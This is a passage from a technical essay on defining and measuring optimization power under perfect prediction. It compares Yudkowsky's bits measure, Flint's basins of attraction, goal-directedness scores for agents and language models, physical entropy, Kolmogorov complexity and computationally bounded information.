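Yudkowsky's wording, taken literally, removes every optimizer, including Shin. That leaves no opponent and nobody to have made the board. *Optimization* accepts something like this when it compares artifacts with a random configuration of matter, but that comparison can't isolate what one player contributed to one game. To isolate that contribution, somebody has to decide which optimizers stay.

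Altair's draft *The optimization toolbox* (2023) sketches a mechanical way to locate an optimizer. The test starts with a board in the Game of Life that moves strongly up some ordering within a given time, then changes a few cells and reruns the board to see whether it still does. If changing certain cells ruins the result, the optimizer is probably in those cells. A perfect predictor could easily carry out this test, but it can mislead, because changing some empty cells might create a glider that destroys the optimizer, even though those cells were never part of it. Altair hopes that changing cells one at a time will avoid most such accidents. The test would still pick out the bottle cap, however, and it finds no particular location for natural selection, which is one of the clearest optimizers we know but has no one part to remove. If someone destroyed a square mile of the Earth's surface,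 life would fill it in again.

The same draft has a measure that avoids removing anything. It scores each state in bits, based on how few states rank at least as high, and calculates how much the score rises from the start of a process to its end. It then subtracts the average rise over a chosen set of starting states. In the example of eight ranked outcomes, a process that goes from fourth best to best gains 2 bits. If the average starting state gains half a bit, the measure comes to 1.5 bits. Even the demon gets a finite answer, because the measure averages over a set of starting states and doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance.

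Altair told Demski that the optimizer is still part of such an average but that all the other possibilities outweigh it. This depends on how we choose the starting states. If every one of them contains a working thermostat, the average gain includes the thermostats' work, so a typical thermostat scores about zero. We therefore have to include enough starting states without a thermostat, though we don't have to find the thermostat itself.

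A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* went further and said that working out the default distribution is basically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure should reflect this, but we have to know how hard it is in each place before we can write down the baseline. That seems too pessimistic for a thermostat, which anyone can switch off for a night to observe the baseline, but about right for a person's whole life.

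### Evidence for an optimizer

Altair called Yudkowsky's measure a direct application of Bayes, and Yudkowsky wrote that it plugs directly into Bayesian updating. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* thought this repeated the fallacy behind p-values. Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio:

odds of an optimizer after seeing x = odds before × P(x | optimizer) ÷ P(x | no optimizer)

Optimization power uses neither of these probabilities. It leaves out how likely *x* would be *with* an optimizer, and it uses the probability of everything at least as good as *x*, where Bayes' rule uses the probability of *x* itself. *Everything Wrong With P-Values Under One Roof* quotes the statistician Harold Jeffreys's complaint that p-values can lead us to reject a true hypothesis because it failed to predict results that never occurred. Optimization power similarly counts better outcomes that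 didn't happen.

The good machine from the earlier example reaches the best of eight outcomes nine times in ten and the second best otherwise. Suppose we see the second-best outcome and wonder whether it came from this machine or from a blind draw. This outcome scores 2 bits of optimization, but the machine produces it with probability 1/10 and the blind draw with probability 1/8. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.8, which is slight evidence against the machine.

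The commenter allowed that Yudkowsky's claim works out if an optimizer is as likely to achieve any one number of bits as any other. Suppose outcomes vary continuously and an optimizer is equally likely to score anything from 0 to 100 bits. At a score of *k* bits, the probability density is 1/100 with an optimizer and 2⁻ᵏ ln 2 without one, so the evidence for an optimizer is

log₂ (2ᵏ ÷ (100 ln 2)) ≈ k − 6.1 bits

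The evidence for an optimizer, in bits, is then the optimization score minus 6.1. The subtraction is needed because we don't know how powerful the optimizer is. A score of 10 bits favors an optimizer by about 15 to 1, and a score below 6.1 bits counts against one. Yudkowsky had allowed for such a subtraction by noting that some of the evidence is used to infer the optimizer's power. But the commenter was right that the assumption needs stating, because the answer changes completely if we expect every optimizer to manage at least 100 bits.

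The likelihood ratio is the right tool for deciding whether an optimizer is present, but it can't measure optimization because it contains no preference ordering, and so doesn't depend on whether the result was good or bad. For a perfect predictor, the ratio is 1 if the robot leaves the room as it would have been anyway, and infinite if the robot changes the result at all, whether it tidies the room or wrecks it.

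## Can the measure compare what was done with what else could have been done?

Once the demon has removed the optimizer, only one outcome can follow, so its score is always zero or infinity. Perfect prediction doesn't shorten a list of alternative actions, however. The friend driving to the airport can go three ways at each of ten intersections, and an observer who knows which way the car will turn can still count the routes it won't take.

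*Measuring Optimization Power* contains a version of this idea. Yudkowsky suggests rating a plan by how improbably high its expected utility is, relative to a measure over all possible plans. The person doing the rating has to know what each plan would lead to, which is a heavy demand on most observers but no trouble for a perfect predictor. In a deterministic world each plan has only one result, so a ranking of results is enough and nobody needs utilities:

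score of a plan = −log₂ (share of all plans that turn out at least as well)

If every turn has equal weight, 29 of the 59,049 routes reach the airport in time, so a drive that arrives in time scores 11 bits. The passenger without a map, the passenger with the map and the demon all get this score. Someone who doesn't know how many routes work has to estimate the score, but a better map brings the estimate closer to 11 bits, not to zero.

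A driver who rolls a die at each intersection and happens to arrive in time also scores 11 bits, so we need the average over many drives to tell skill from luck. The friend, who arrives in time on 99 percent of drives, averages 10.9 bits, while the driver with the die averages about 0.005. Even the demon, who foresees every roll, calculates the same averages.

The score depends on the list of plans. Suppose we also count a U-turn as an option at each intersection, and that any U-turn makes the car late. There are now 1,048,576 routes, of which the same 29 work, so the friend's score for the same drive rises to 15.1 bits.

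### Reaching the same end from many starting points

We can vary the starting point instead of the actions. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) does this by defining an optimizing system as one that reaches its few target states from many starting points and despite disturbances. It calls those starting points the basin of attraction.

One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program still arrives at the same answer. Likewise, if someone removes a wall from a half-built house at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls don't recover like this, because moving one ball while they are all in motion changes where they come to rest. A satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit, and so does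 the asteroid in the earlier example.

Suppose a grid has 1,024 possible states, and a deterministic rule takes each state to the next. After ten steps, 1,000 of the starting states have led to one of four target states. The system actually starts in state 517 and reaches a target on the tenth step, as a perfect predictor knew it would.

A second system has the same 1,024 states, but its rule only shuffles them, so no two starting states ever end in the same place. This system could take state 517 through the same ten steps to the same target. The two histories would be identical, and the systems would differ only in what would happen from the other 1,023 starting states, which neither started from.

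Flint doesn't measure convergence in bits, but we can do so by comparing the share of starting states that reach the targets with the share of all states that are targets:

| System | Starting states that end in the four targets | Share | Gain over the targets' share of all states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converging | 1,000 | 97.7% | 8.0 bits |
| Shuffling | 4 | 0.4% | 0 bits |
| Motionless | 4 | 0.4% | 0 bits |

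A perfect predictor gets the same table as anyone else who works through all 1,024 cases. What it learns from them is how the system would respond to a disturbance, which no forecast of the actual run contains. (One reader pointed out that Flint's clause about disturbances is redundant, because pushing the system into another state of the basin is the same as starting it there.)

The table also shows why a bottle cap doesn't qualify. Water inside the bottle stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. Flint answers that it is a mistake to ask whether Filan's liver is the part that optimizes, like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A person earning money, together with the surrounding economy, is an optimizing system, and the liver is a necessary part of it.

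So Flint doesn't have to find the optimizer before measuring anything, which was the main difficulty with removing it. But Flint's definition doesn't measure how much each part of the system contributed. When Filan plays Go with Shin standing behind him, the whole system reliably reaches a win for Filan's side, and we can't tell from the definition how much of that was Filan's doing.

Optimization still comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many positions, but a barrier can stop it. If a robot lifts the ball over barriers, the system can cope with many more disturbances, so Flint says it optimizes more strongly. The system is also fragile in new ways, since flipping one bit in the robot's memory might make the robot carry the ball to the top instead.

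Demski remarks that Flint's approach works for "be president" but not so well for "become President in 2030", because it requires a system whose dynamics are stable over time. Another reader brought up programs that find a function's minimum in one step by solving an equation. These programs certainly seem to optimize, but they have no intermediate guess to disturb. Ranking plans handles both cases, since it requires only one result and a list of alternatives.

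### One trajectory against the average

Altair credits Flint with the idea behind the measure described earlier, which compares one trajectory's climb up the preference ordering with the average climb. Demski replied that Flint doesn't do this. In the essay, Flint looks for basins in the dynamics of the whole system and never compares a candidate optimizer with an average. Altair agreed that the measure wasn't meant as a summary of Flint's framework, which had merged with Altair's own views.

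Demski is right about the essay, and the grid shows that the difference matters. If the four targets rank equally at the top and all other states equally at the bottom, a target is worth 8 bits and any other state 0, so the run from state 517 climbs 8 bits in either system. In the converging system, if the four targets stay where they are, the average climb is 7.8 bits, and the run exceeds it by only 0.2 bits. In the shuffling system, the gains and losses cancel, so the average climb is 0 and the same run exceeds it by 8 bits. Altair's comparison therefore gives a lucky run in the shuffling system a far higher score than a typical run in the converging system, which Flint would call an optimizer.

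Altair accepts that a process shouldn't register as an optimizer if most other trajectories climb as far. But, as with the thermostat, the result changes if we include enough states that contain no optimizer. If we add motionless states to the converging system until it has 1,048,576 states in all, the average climb falls to almost nothing. A target is then worth 18 bits, and the run that used to beat the average by 0.2 bits beats it by about 18. The demon can calculate both figures, but it can't work out from the run how many motionless states to include.

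### A random policy as the baseline

Maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compares an agent with one that chooses at random. It applies to a policy, which is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. To score a policy against a known goal:

1. For every average utility that an agent could attain, find the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible.
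2. Choose whichever of these model policies best predicts the agent's actual choices.
3. Subtract how well a uniformly random policy predicts them.

In the paper's first example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and then moves left or right. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 1 bit, one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.28 bits, and one that moves at random scores 0. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give 0.69 and 0.19 for the first two.) A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

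A perfect predictor could foresee every mistake the 80 percent mouse makes. It would still get 0.28 bits over the same set of trials, because the model policies predict from the goal alone and leave out whatever in the mouse's brain causes the mistakes. But if it scored the trials one by one, it would get 1 bit for each, including the mistakes. So somebody has to decide which trials to score together.

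The researchers tested the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in one top corner and has to reach the other without falling off the cliff between them, while wind sometimes blows it toward the edge. When the researchers raised the share of random moves in the best policy from 10 to 90 percent, its score fell toward zero. They then extended the goal from one square to as many as four and used the best policy for each version. The score fell as the task got easier, even though every policy was optimal. Ranking plans has the same effect, since a success scores fewer bits when more plans succeed.

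One problem with comparing an agent to a random policy is that a low score may show a lack of ability rather than a lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, keep the random baseline but add an upper limit that depends on what the agent is capable of:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result within the agent's capabilities − random result)

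In one task, a language model had to measure some blocks with an imprecise instrument and build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The researchers first tested how accurately each model could estimate the height of a single block when it had nothing else to do. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. A model would score 2/3 if random pairs averaged 15 centimeters, its simulated towers averaged 18 and its actual towers averaged 17. Most of the eight models, all from early 2025 or before, didn't make full use of their abilities, often because they took too few measurements.

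These scores also depend on choosing the right goal. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared a language model's moves through small mazes with the best possible moves. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its suboptimal moves took it toward the key. In another maze, two equally short paths led to the goal, and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in 67 percent of runs. A ranking by distance to the goal gives both paths the same score, so it misses this preference.

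Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Each answer gives a different utility function and possibly a different score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* similarly concedes that any deterministic policy is maximally directed toward its own actions if we allow goals that refer to them.

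This is a fair criticism of the claim to objectivity, but it is a different problem from the demon's. Learning more about the mouse may help us choose a goal to test. Once we have fixed the goal, the available actions and the trials, further knowledge doesn't make the score disappear.

### What could a determined optimizer have done?

In a deterministic world, the friend's brain and the traffic settled every turn in advance, but we can still say that the friend could have taken any of the other 59,048 routes. A commenter under *[ASoT] Probability Infects Concepts it Touches* explained that considering people as decision-makers means comparing what would happen if they decided one way or another. If we say that their personality and goals dictate the decision, we are instead treating them as "one of the fixed features of the world".

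The commenter saw that these comparisons can become unrealistic. A dictator's bodyguards have the power to kill him, but he chose them for their loyalty, so it is odd to call his murder a real possibility. The commenter answered that a decision-maker could physically do almost anything, since a person might suddenly become mentally ill and a gamma ray might flip a bit in a computer. That answer doesn't help with a perfect predictor, who knows about every illness and gamma ray.

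*Possibility and Could-ness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a better answer by treating "could" as a label that a planner attaches to the states it can reach. A planning program has to treat its basic actions as available, because otherwise it would have nothing to search through. Other states count as reachable if those actions lead to them. In Yudkowsky's example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window. A planner can reason this way even if no other choice was physically possible, just as a deterministic chess program works out the consequences of many moves it was never going to play.

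The demon can use "could" in the same sense. It changes the turns in its model of the drive, keeps the car and the streets the same, and calculates where the car ends up. This is a smaller intervention than removing the tidying robot, because the friend stays in the car.

An agent reasoning about its own choices has a harder problem if it is a deterministic program, because supposing that it chooses differently means supposing that the program gives an output it doesn't give, which is logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment needs an account of such impossible suppositions, and they discuss two attempts to provide one. Someone scoring the drive from outside can avoid this problem, because a model in which the car turns left where the real one turned right contains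 no contradiction.

We still have to decide which alternatives count. Flying over the traffic shouldn't, since the car can't fly. But a complete description of the friend rules out every route except the one actually taken. To have more than one route to compare, we have to take account of what the car can do and ignore what the friend intends. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* chooses the alternatives differently, by holding the agent's abilities fixed and varying how fully the agent uses them.

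This way of drawing up the list gives a sensible answer for the asteroid, which has no controls, so its list has only one entry and it scores 0 bits. The liver remains a problem for anyone who wants to score it separately. It could secrete many other mixtures of chemicals, most of which would kill Filan, so its normal behavior ranks very high when judged by Filan's bank balance.

### Two buttons

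A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best world you can conceive of and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but Yudkowsky's measure assigns far more optimization power to pressing the first.

How large the difference is depends on what we rank:

| What we rank | Best-world button | Taco button |
|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds, if one in 2¹⁰⁰ is as good as the best and one in four is at least as good as a world with a taco | 100 bits | 2 bits |
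| The two buttons | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 4,096 possible arm movements, of which four press each button | 10 bits | 9 bits |

Ranking actions instead of worlds removes most of the gap. The one bit that remains seems right, since one button was the better choice. But the scores in the last two rows differ by 9 bits, even though the person and the buttons are the same. Another reader raised the same difficulty with the example of a child picking up a toy. An adult would usually do better than the child, but perhaps not if the adult had to choose the angle of every joint or the timing of every nerve signal.

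The commenter with the buttons wanted a measure of how hard a goal is to achieve. Ranking plans partly does this, because it accounts for the surroundings. If a bottle of water is beside you, many simple plans will get you a drink, but hardly any will if you have to build the bottle out of scattered atoms.

Optimization power doesn't measure effort, though. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post compared climbing the only hill in a landscape with finding the highest of many peaks. Even if both summits take up the same share of the ground, the second task seems to call for a better optimizer. Yudkowsky replied that the comparison was about effort, which depends on how a particular mind searches, whereas optimization power only adds up a measure over the possibilities. A later commenter drew the same distinction between effort and power. Other people notice power when someone keeps getting results,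 even if they don't know how that person found them. If we accept the distinction, the two buttons show only that the same effort can have very different effects.

We can list the alternatives in more than one way. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue's programmers optimized once, while the program has to optimize in every game. If each position offers 37 legal moves and Deep Blue always finds the best, it scores 5.2 bits per move, or about 208 bits in a 40-move game, and the total keeps growing as it plays. If we instead rank Deep Blue among all the programs that IBM might have written, we score that choice once, however many games the program plays.

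The measure therefore now depends on a choice of alternatives instead of a choice of a state of knowledge. Sometimes the optimizer narrows that choice, as when a chess program works from a list of legal moves. A thermostat doesn't consider any alternatives, so somebody has to supply them, along with their weights. The demon can calculate a score for any list and weights we give it, but it can't determine from where the car will go whether U-turns belong on the list.

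## Does entropy in physics face the same problem, and does its answer carry over?

Physicists also have to choose what to count when they assign an entropy to a gas. Demski compared studying agents from the standpoint of complete knowledge to trying to understand physical entropy without uncertainty. But a commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* wrote that if entropy reflects our ignorance, we seem stuck saying that "ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain of their state", which seems wrong.

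A *microstate* specifies the position and velocity of every particle in a system. An experimenter who measures a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and volume, knows only that the microstate is one of a vast number, W, that fit the measurements. If these are all equally likely, the entropy is log₂ W bits. According to the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system tends to rise and practically never falls by a noticeable amount.

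Entropy faces the same problem as optimization power. For Laplace's demon, only one microstate fits what it knows, so W is 1 and the entropy is 0. The entropy stays at 0 because in a deterministic world one microstate leads to exactly one later microstate. The demon could watch an ice cube melt and never find that entropy had increased.

According to *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989), the physicists James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann already suspected that entropy measures ignorance. Maxwell described dissipated energy as energy that we can't get hold of and direct as we please. He thought the idea of dissipation would never occur to a being that could trace every molecule and seize it at the right moment, or to one that could make no use of energy at all. It occurs only to beings like us, who fall between these extremes. Laplace's demon differs from the first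 being because it only predicts. If it couldn't also act on the molecules, it would get no work out of a gas, even if it foresaw every collision.

### Two kinds of argon

Jaynes (1992) made this dependence on knowledge and control precise in *The Gibbs Paradox*. The paradox concerns a container with equal amounts of gas on either side of a partition. Removing the partition lets the gas from each side spread through the whole container. This raises entropy by one bit per molecule if the two gases are different, however similar they are, but doesn't raise it at all if they are the same.

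Jaynes credits Gibbs with the explanation that undoing the mixing means something different in each case. With different gases, we have to return each kind of molecule to its own side, which takes work. With a single gas, we only have to put the partition back, because we can't measure any difference between the result and what we started with.

Jaynes then imagines that argon comes in two kinds that nobody can yet tell apart. One kind can pass through whifnium, an undiscovered element, and the other can't. Suppose a container at 300 kelvin holds half a mole of each kind, one on each side of a partition. Today's experimenters remove the partition, notice no change and correctly assign no increase in entropy. Experimenters in the next century put a whifnium piston beside the partition. One kind of argon passes through the piston while the other pushes it, which yields about 860 joules of work.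 A second piston, made of an element with the opposite property, yields another 860. The total is the work thermodynamics predicts from an entropy increase of one bit per molecule.

If the later experimenters leave out the pistons, every atom may follow the same path it would have a century before. The later experimenters will still say that entropy has risen, and neither group is mistaken. Jaynes compares this to fishing, where the number of fish you can catch is an objective fact but depends on how much you know about fish.

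Jaynes fixes the set of quantities, seldom more than four, that an experimenter can measure and control. Once someone has chosen the set, anyone can calculate W, whatever else they know. The later experimenters can go back to the old set and still predict every experiment that doesn't involve the new elements. But they have to keep to the set they chose, because someone who secretly used the pistons could convince a person with the old set that heat had turned entirely into work, in violation of the second law.

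This also answers the complaint about ice. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules at 273 kelvin, which raises its entropy by about 1.3 × 10²³ bits. The description "a gram of water at 0 degrees" therefore fits 2 to that power times as many microstates as "a gram of ice at 0 degrees". The ice melts because the room heats it, not because anyone is uncertain about its microstate, and the melting increases the uncertainty of anyone who measures only temperature, pressure and mass.

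The same method works for optimization, up to a point. Someone can specify which facts about a bedroom the baseline may use, such as the temperatures inside and outside at midnight. The demon can then calculate how many of the microstates that fit those facts lead to a reading near 20 degrees in the morning. It can weight the microstates as physicists do, giving equal weight to equal volumes of possible positions and velocities.

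In physics, though, an experiment can reveal that someone left out a relevant quantity, because the system yields more work than the assigned entropy allows. We have no similar test for whether the facts about the bedroom should include the thermostat, and including it would again bring the thermostat's score close to zero.

### The complexity of a single arrangement

Another approach assigns a number to a single microstate, regardless of which others are possible. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given record. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness*, explain the idea with two strings of 30 coin tosses, one irregular and one all zeros. The two are equally probable, but only the string of zeros looks suspicious. "Print thirty zeros" fully describes it, while the shortest description they can find of the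 irregular string spells out all 30 digits.

A record's complexity depends on the language used to describe it, since a language could have a short word for the irregular string. But Andrey Kolmogorov proved that changing from one general-purpose computer to another changes the complexity of any record by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long records. It is harder to be sure that a record has no short description. The binary digits of the square root of two look random, for instance, but a short program can print them. No general method can find the shortest program for every record, so people can usually find only an upper limit on a record's complexity.

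### Zurek's sum

Zurek proposed that physical entropy has two parts, the uncertainty that remains after an observer's measurements and the complexity of the data already collected:

physical entropy = remaining uncertainty + complexity of the data

A box holds 1,000 particles, and an observer records only whether each one is in the left or right half. At first, all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements are equally likely.

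| Situation | Remaining uncertainty | Complexity of the data | Physical entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any measurement | 1,000 bits | About 0 | 1,000 bits |
| Typical arrangement, half the particles measured | 500 bits | About 500 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| Typical arrangement, all measured | 0 | About 1,000 bits | About 1,000 bits |
| 900 on the left and 100 on the right, scattered irregularly, all measured | 0 | About 470 bits | About 470 bits |
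| All on the left, all measured | 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Measuring a typical arrangement reduces the observer's uncertainty but lengthens the shortest description of what the observer knows by the same number of bits, so the total doesn't change. Almost every arrangement is typical, since fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the full list of 1,000 digits. A perfect predictor would therefore usually find about 1,000 bits of entropy in the box rather than none.

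Zurek counts the data because storing it affects how much work an observer can extract. Maxwell's demon is an imagined being that watches the molecules of a gas and sorts them. At room temperature, knowing which half of the box a particle is in can yield at most about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work. After recording this for 1,000 particles, the demon has 1,000 bits in its memory, which it must erase before it can start again. Erasing a bit takes at least as much energy as the bit can yield, a result called Landauer's principle. For a typical arrangement of particles, erasing the record therefore uses up at least all the work the demon gained. If all the particles were on the left, the demon could compress its record to a few bits before erasing it and keep nearly all the work.

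In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) agree that anyone who uses knowledge has to store it physically, for example in a brain. But they object that Zurek's sum still depends on who has measured what. If all the particles happen to be on the left, the sum is 1,000 bits until somebody measures them and almost zero afterward.

Ebtekar and Hutter prefer a definition by the computer scientist Péter Gács, which fixes in advance how finely to describe a system and then takes the complexity of that description, with a correction if some descriptions cover more microstates than others. Under this definition, the orderly gas has almost no entropy even before anyone looks. They illustrate the advantage with a robot that flips a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. An observer who averages over both possibilities would conclude that the battery can supply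 half a charge of work, but it can actually supply either a full charge or none.

### Does optimizing a system make it simpler?

Altair answered the complaint about ice in a similar way. An ice cube has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the same amount of liquid water, and this is a fact about the world rather than about our beliefs. Altair then suggested that a system is *objectively* optimized when the complexity of its state falls, but was still working through the math. This would answer the objection from a perfect predictor, since the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the state doesn't depend on what anyone can foresee.

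In a closed, deterministic world with reversible laws, however, complexity hardly changes at all. As with the life histories of Kapelko's agents, a program can print the state *t* ticks later from the present state, the laws and the number *t*, so the later state can be more complex only by about the length of the laws and of *t*. Since the laws are reversible, we can also start with the later state and run them backward, so complexity can't fall by more than this either:

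change in complexity, up or down ≤ length of the laws + length of *t* + a constant

Ebtekar and Hutter assume that the laws have a short description. They also calculate that we can write down any time up to the age of the universe in fewer than 219 bits, even in units of the Planck time (about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds). Melting one gram of ice is supposed to raise entropy by 10²³ bits, but the length of an exact description of the whole world can't change by that much.

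Zurek showed that complexity can grow with the logarithm of the elapsed time. If a simple reversible rule took the box of 1,000 particles through all its arrangements in turn, complexity could reach 500 bits only after about 2⁵⁰⁰ ticks. Zurek acknowledged that real gases become disordered much faster, so this growth is far too slow to explain how they do.

Complexity can rise substantially only if we describe the world with limited precision, because the details we leave out then affect what happens next much as coin tosses would. Assuming these effects depend only on the present description and not on earlier ones, Ebtekar and Hutter prove that the chance of complexity falling by more than *k* bits is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, apart from a small allowance for elapsed time. Large falls are therefore extremely unlikely. So with either kind of description, a large fall has to be local, and something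 outside has to make up for it.

Maxwell's demon shows how this works. Suppose its memory starts as 1,000 zeros and the particles are in a typical arrangement:

| Step | Complexity of the gas | Complexity of the memory | Complexity of both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 bits | About 0 | 1,000 bits |
| The demon copies the arrangement into its memory | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
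| The demon uses the copy to move every particle to the left | About 0 | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |

Copying the arrangement adds nothing to the total, because a program that can print it once can easily print it twice. By the end, the gas has lost 1,000 bits and the memory has gained them. If the demon then clears its memory, the bits pass into the surroundings as heat.

On Altair's proposal, the demon has optimized the gas but not the gas and the memory together. *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests a reason to draw the boundary around the gas. Yudkowsky imagines a switch whose position is unknown and will determine whether the world is saved or destroyed. Anyone who forces it into the right position has to dump one bit of entropy somewhere else, perhaps as a photon of waste heat. This counts as optimization because we care about the switch and not about the photon. Yudkowsky argues that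 if our preferences didn't separate what we care about from everything else, the second law would prevent us from optimizing anything.

### Complex goals and frozen ponds

So we can use preferences to decide where to look for a fall in complexity, but complexity doesn't depend on them. Both positions of Yudkowsky's switch are equally simple, so forcing it into the wrong position scores the same as forcing it into the one that saves the world. Similarly, a chess position in which White has won is about as complex as its mirror image, in which Black has won.

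Many goals also require complexity to rise. Someone who replaces the password "aaaaaaaa" with a random one makes it more complex on purpose. Writing a play on blank paper makes the pages more complex, and replacing every letter of the play with an A makes them simpler again.

When the thermostat heats a sealed room, the state of the air's molecules becomes more complex, because warm air has higher entropy than the same air when cold. But an hourly record of the room's temperature becomes simpler if it reads 20 degrees all night. So whether the thermostat optimizes the room depends on which quantities we include in the description, which is the same choice Jaynes's experimenters face.

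Ebtekar and Hutter give a model of reproduction that raises the same difficulty, although they don't discuss Altair's proposal. Their simulated organism has a memory partly filled with zeros. It swaps some zeros for 12 random characters from its surroundings, then copies its genome into the space it has cleared. To replace the zeros, it expels the random characters, takes in the string "YummyAlphabetSoup" and compresses it. If the genome is hard to compress, reproduction leaves the patch of surroundings that now contains the copy about as complex as it was before.

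Ebtekar and Hutter also mention *logical depth*, a measure that the physicist Charles Bennett developed to capture the intricate structure of living things. An object's depth is roughly how long the shortest programs that output its description take to run. A genome can have great depth, because only a long process could have produced it, while a perfect crystal and a random gas are both shallow. Depth helps with the objection that valuable things can be complex, but it doesn't reflect preferences either. A cancer cell's genome is nearly the same as a healthy cell's, so we expect the two to have similar depth.

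A freezing pond poses the opposite problem. Each gram of water loses about 10²³ bits of entropy as it freezes, while the room-tidying robot scored only 11 bits of optimization. We can't disqualify the pond for giving off heat to its surroundings, because the robot does too.

Altair could accept the pond as an optimizer, since we can choose an ordering that ranks simpler states higher. Freezing water then optimizes for simplicity much as a river optimizes for low ground. But this gives us a measure for only one goal, and the robot's owner wants a tidy room rather than the simplest possible one, which would be empty.

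Complexity varies by a fixed amount from one computer to another, and this is also a more serious problem for optimization than for physics. Ebtekar and Hutter pessimistically allow for a difference of 12 gibibytes, or about 10¹¹ bits. That is negligible compared with the 10²³ bits in a gram of water, but far more than the robot's 11 bits.

We can bring the goal back in by asking how much it shortens a description of what happened. Ebtekar and Hutter present a way to describe an item in two parts, first specifying a set that contains it and then giving its number within that set. They suggest estimating the entropy of a bookshelf this way, by counting the arrangements that fit how someone has sorted the books.

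We can apply this method to the drive to the airport. Listing ten turns with three options each takes 15.8 bits. Given the map and the goal, we could instead specify "the seventeenth of the 29 routes that arrive in time", which takes 4.9 bits. This saves 11 bits, the same as the score from ranking all the routes. A perfect predictor gets this figure too, because the figure is the difference in length between two descriptions of the same route. But the saving, like the earlier score, depends on which routes we count.

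## Should the measure assume an observer of limited ability?

Some writers accept that optimization is relative to an observer and try to work out which observer to use. This could help even a perfect predictor, because the predictor doesn't have to use its own beliefs. It can calculate what the airport passenger without a map believes, and find that this passenger's confidence in arriving exceeds the independence baseline by 11 bits. If the predictor learned more about the streets, that figure wouldn't change, since the passenger would still have no map.

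Choosing a less capable observer doesn't help if we only measure how surprising the result was. The 1.44-bit limit applies to any observer who is calibrated about results, and the thermostat's owner, who is far from omniscient, scores a warm bedroom at 0.03 bits. We have to ask something else about the limited observer, such as what they can work out from what they know, or whether they would copy the optimizer's choices.

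### Missing information and missing computation

A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, and everyone knows how it works. There are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so the entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. But if the generator is secure, an observer with an ordinary computer can do practically no better than give each new bit an even chance of being 0 or 1.

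| Observer | Uncertainty before seeing any output | Uncertainty after seeing the first 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the seed | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Unlimited computing power, no seed | 256 bits | About 0 bits |
| Ordinary computer, no seed | About 1,000,000 bits | About 999,000 bits |

The two observers without the seed have the same information throughout. After 1,000 bits, the one with unlimited computing power can try all of the about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds and keep the one that fits. The other doesn't have enough computing power to try them all.

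*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result. The proof describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't give an exact figure for 256 bits. It also assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers conjecture but nobody has proved.

Suppose a player who knows the seed correctly calls the next 20 bits. Both observers expected this because they knew the player had the seed. If the calls were unrelated to the output, they would all be right only about once in a million tries, so the observer with an ordinary computer measures a gap of 20 bits between belief and the independence baseline. The observer with unlimited computing power has already worked out the 20 bits and measures no gap.

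A weak chess player is in a similar position, because they can see the whole board and lack only the ability to calculate. Finzi and colleagues raise the same issue about AlphaZero, a program that started with only the rules of board games and became superhuman by playing against itself. The rules and the learning method are simple to describe, so entropy and Kolmogorov complexity both seem to imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. They think this conclusion clearly misses the point.

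### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to the prediction methods that an observer is able to use:

usable information in X about Y = lowest average surprise at Y without X − lowest average surprise at Y with X

Each lowest value is the best result any of the observer's methods can achieve. If the observer can use every possible method, the formula gives ordinary mutual information.

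Suppose an enemy is as likely to attack as not, and an encrypted message reveals whether it will. A reader who can't break the cipher has 1 bit of uncertainty with or without the message, so the message contains no usable information for that reader. For a reader with unlimited computing power, it contains 1 bit. Decrypting the message raises its usable information for the first reader from 0 bits to 1, although in ordinary information theory, processing a message can't add information about the enemy's plan.

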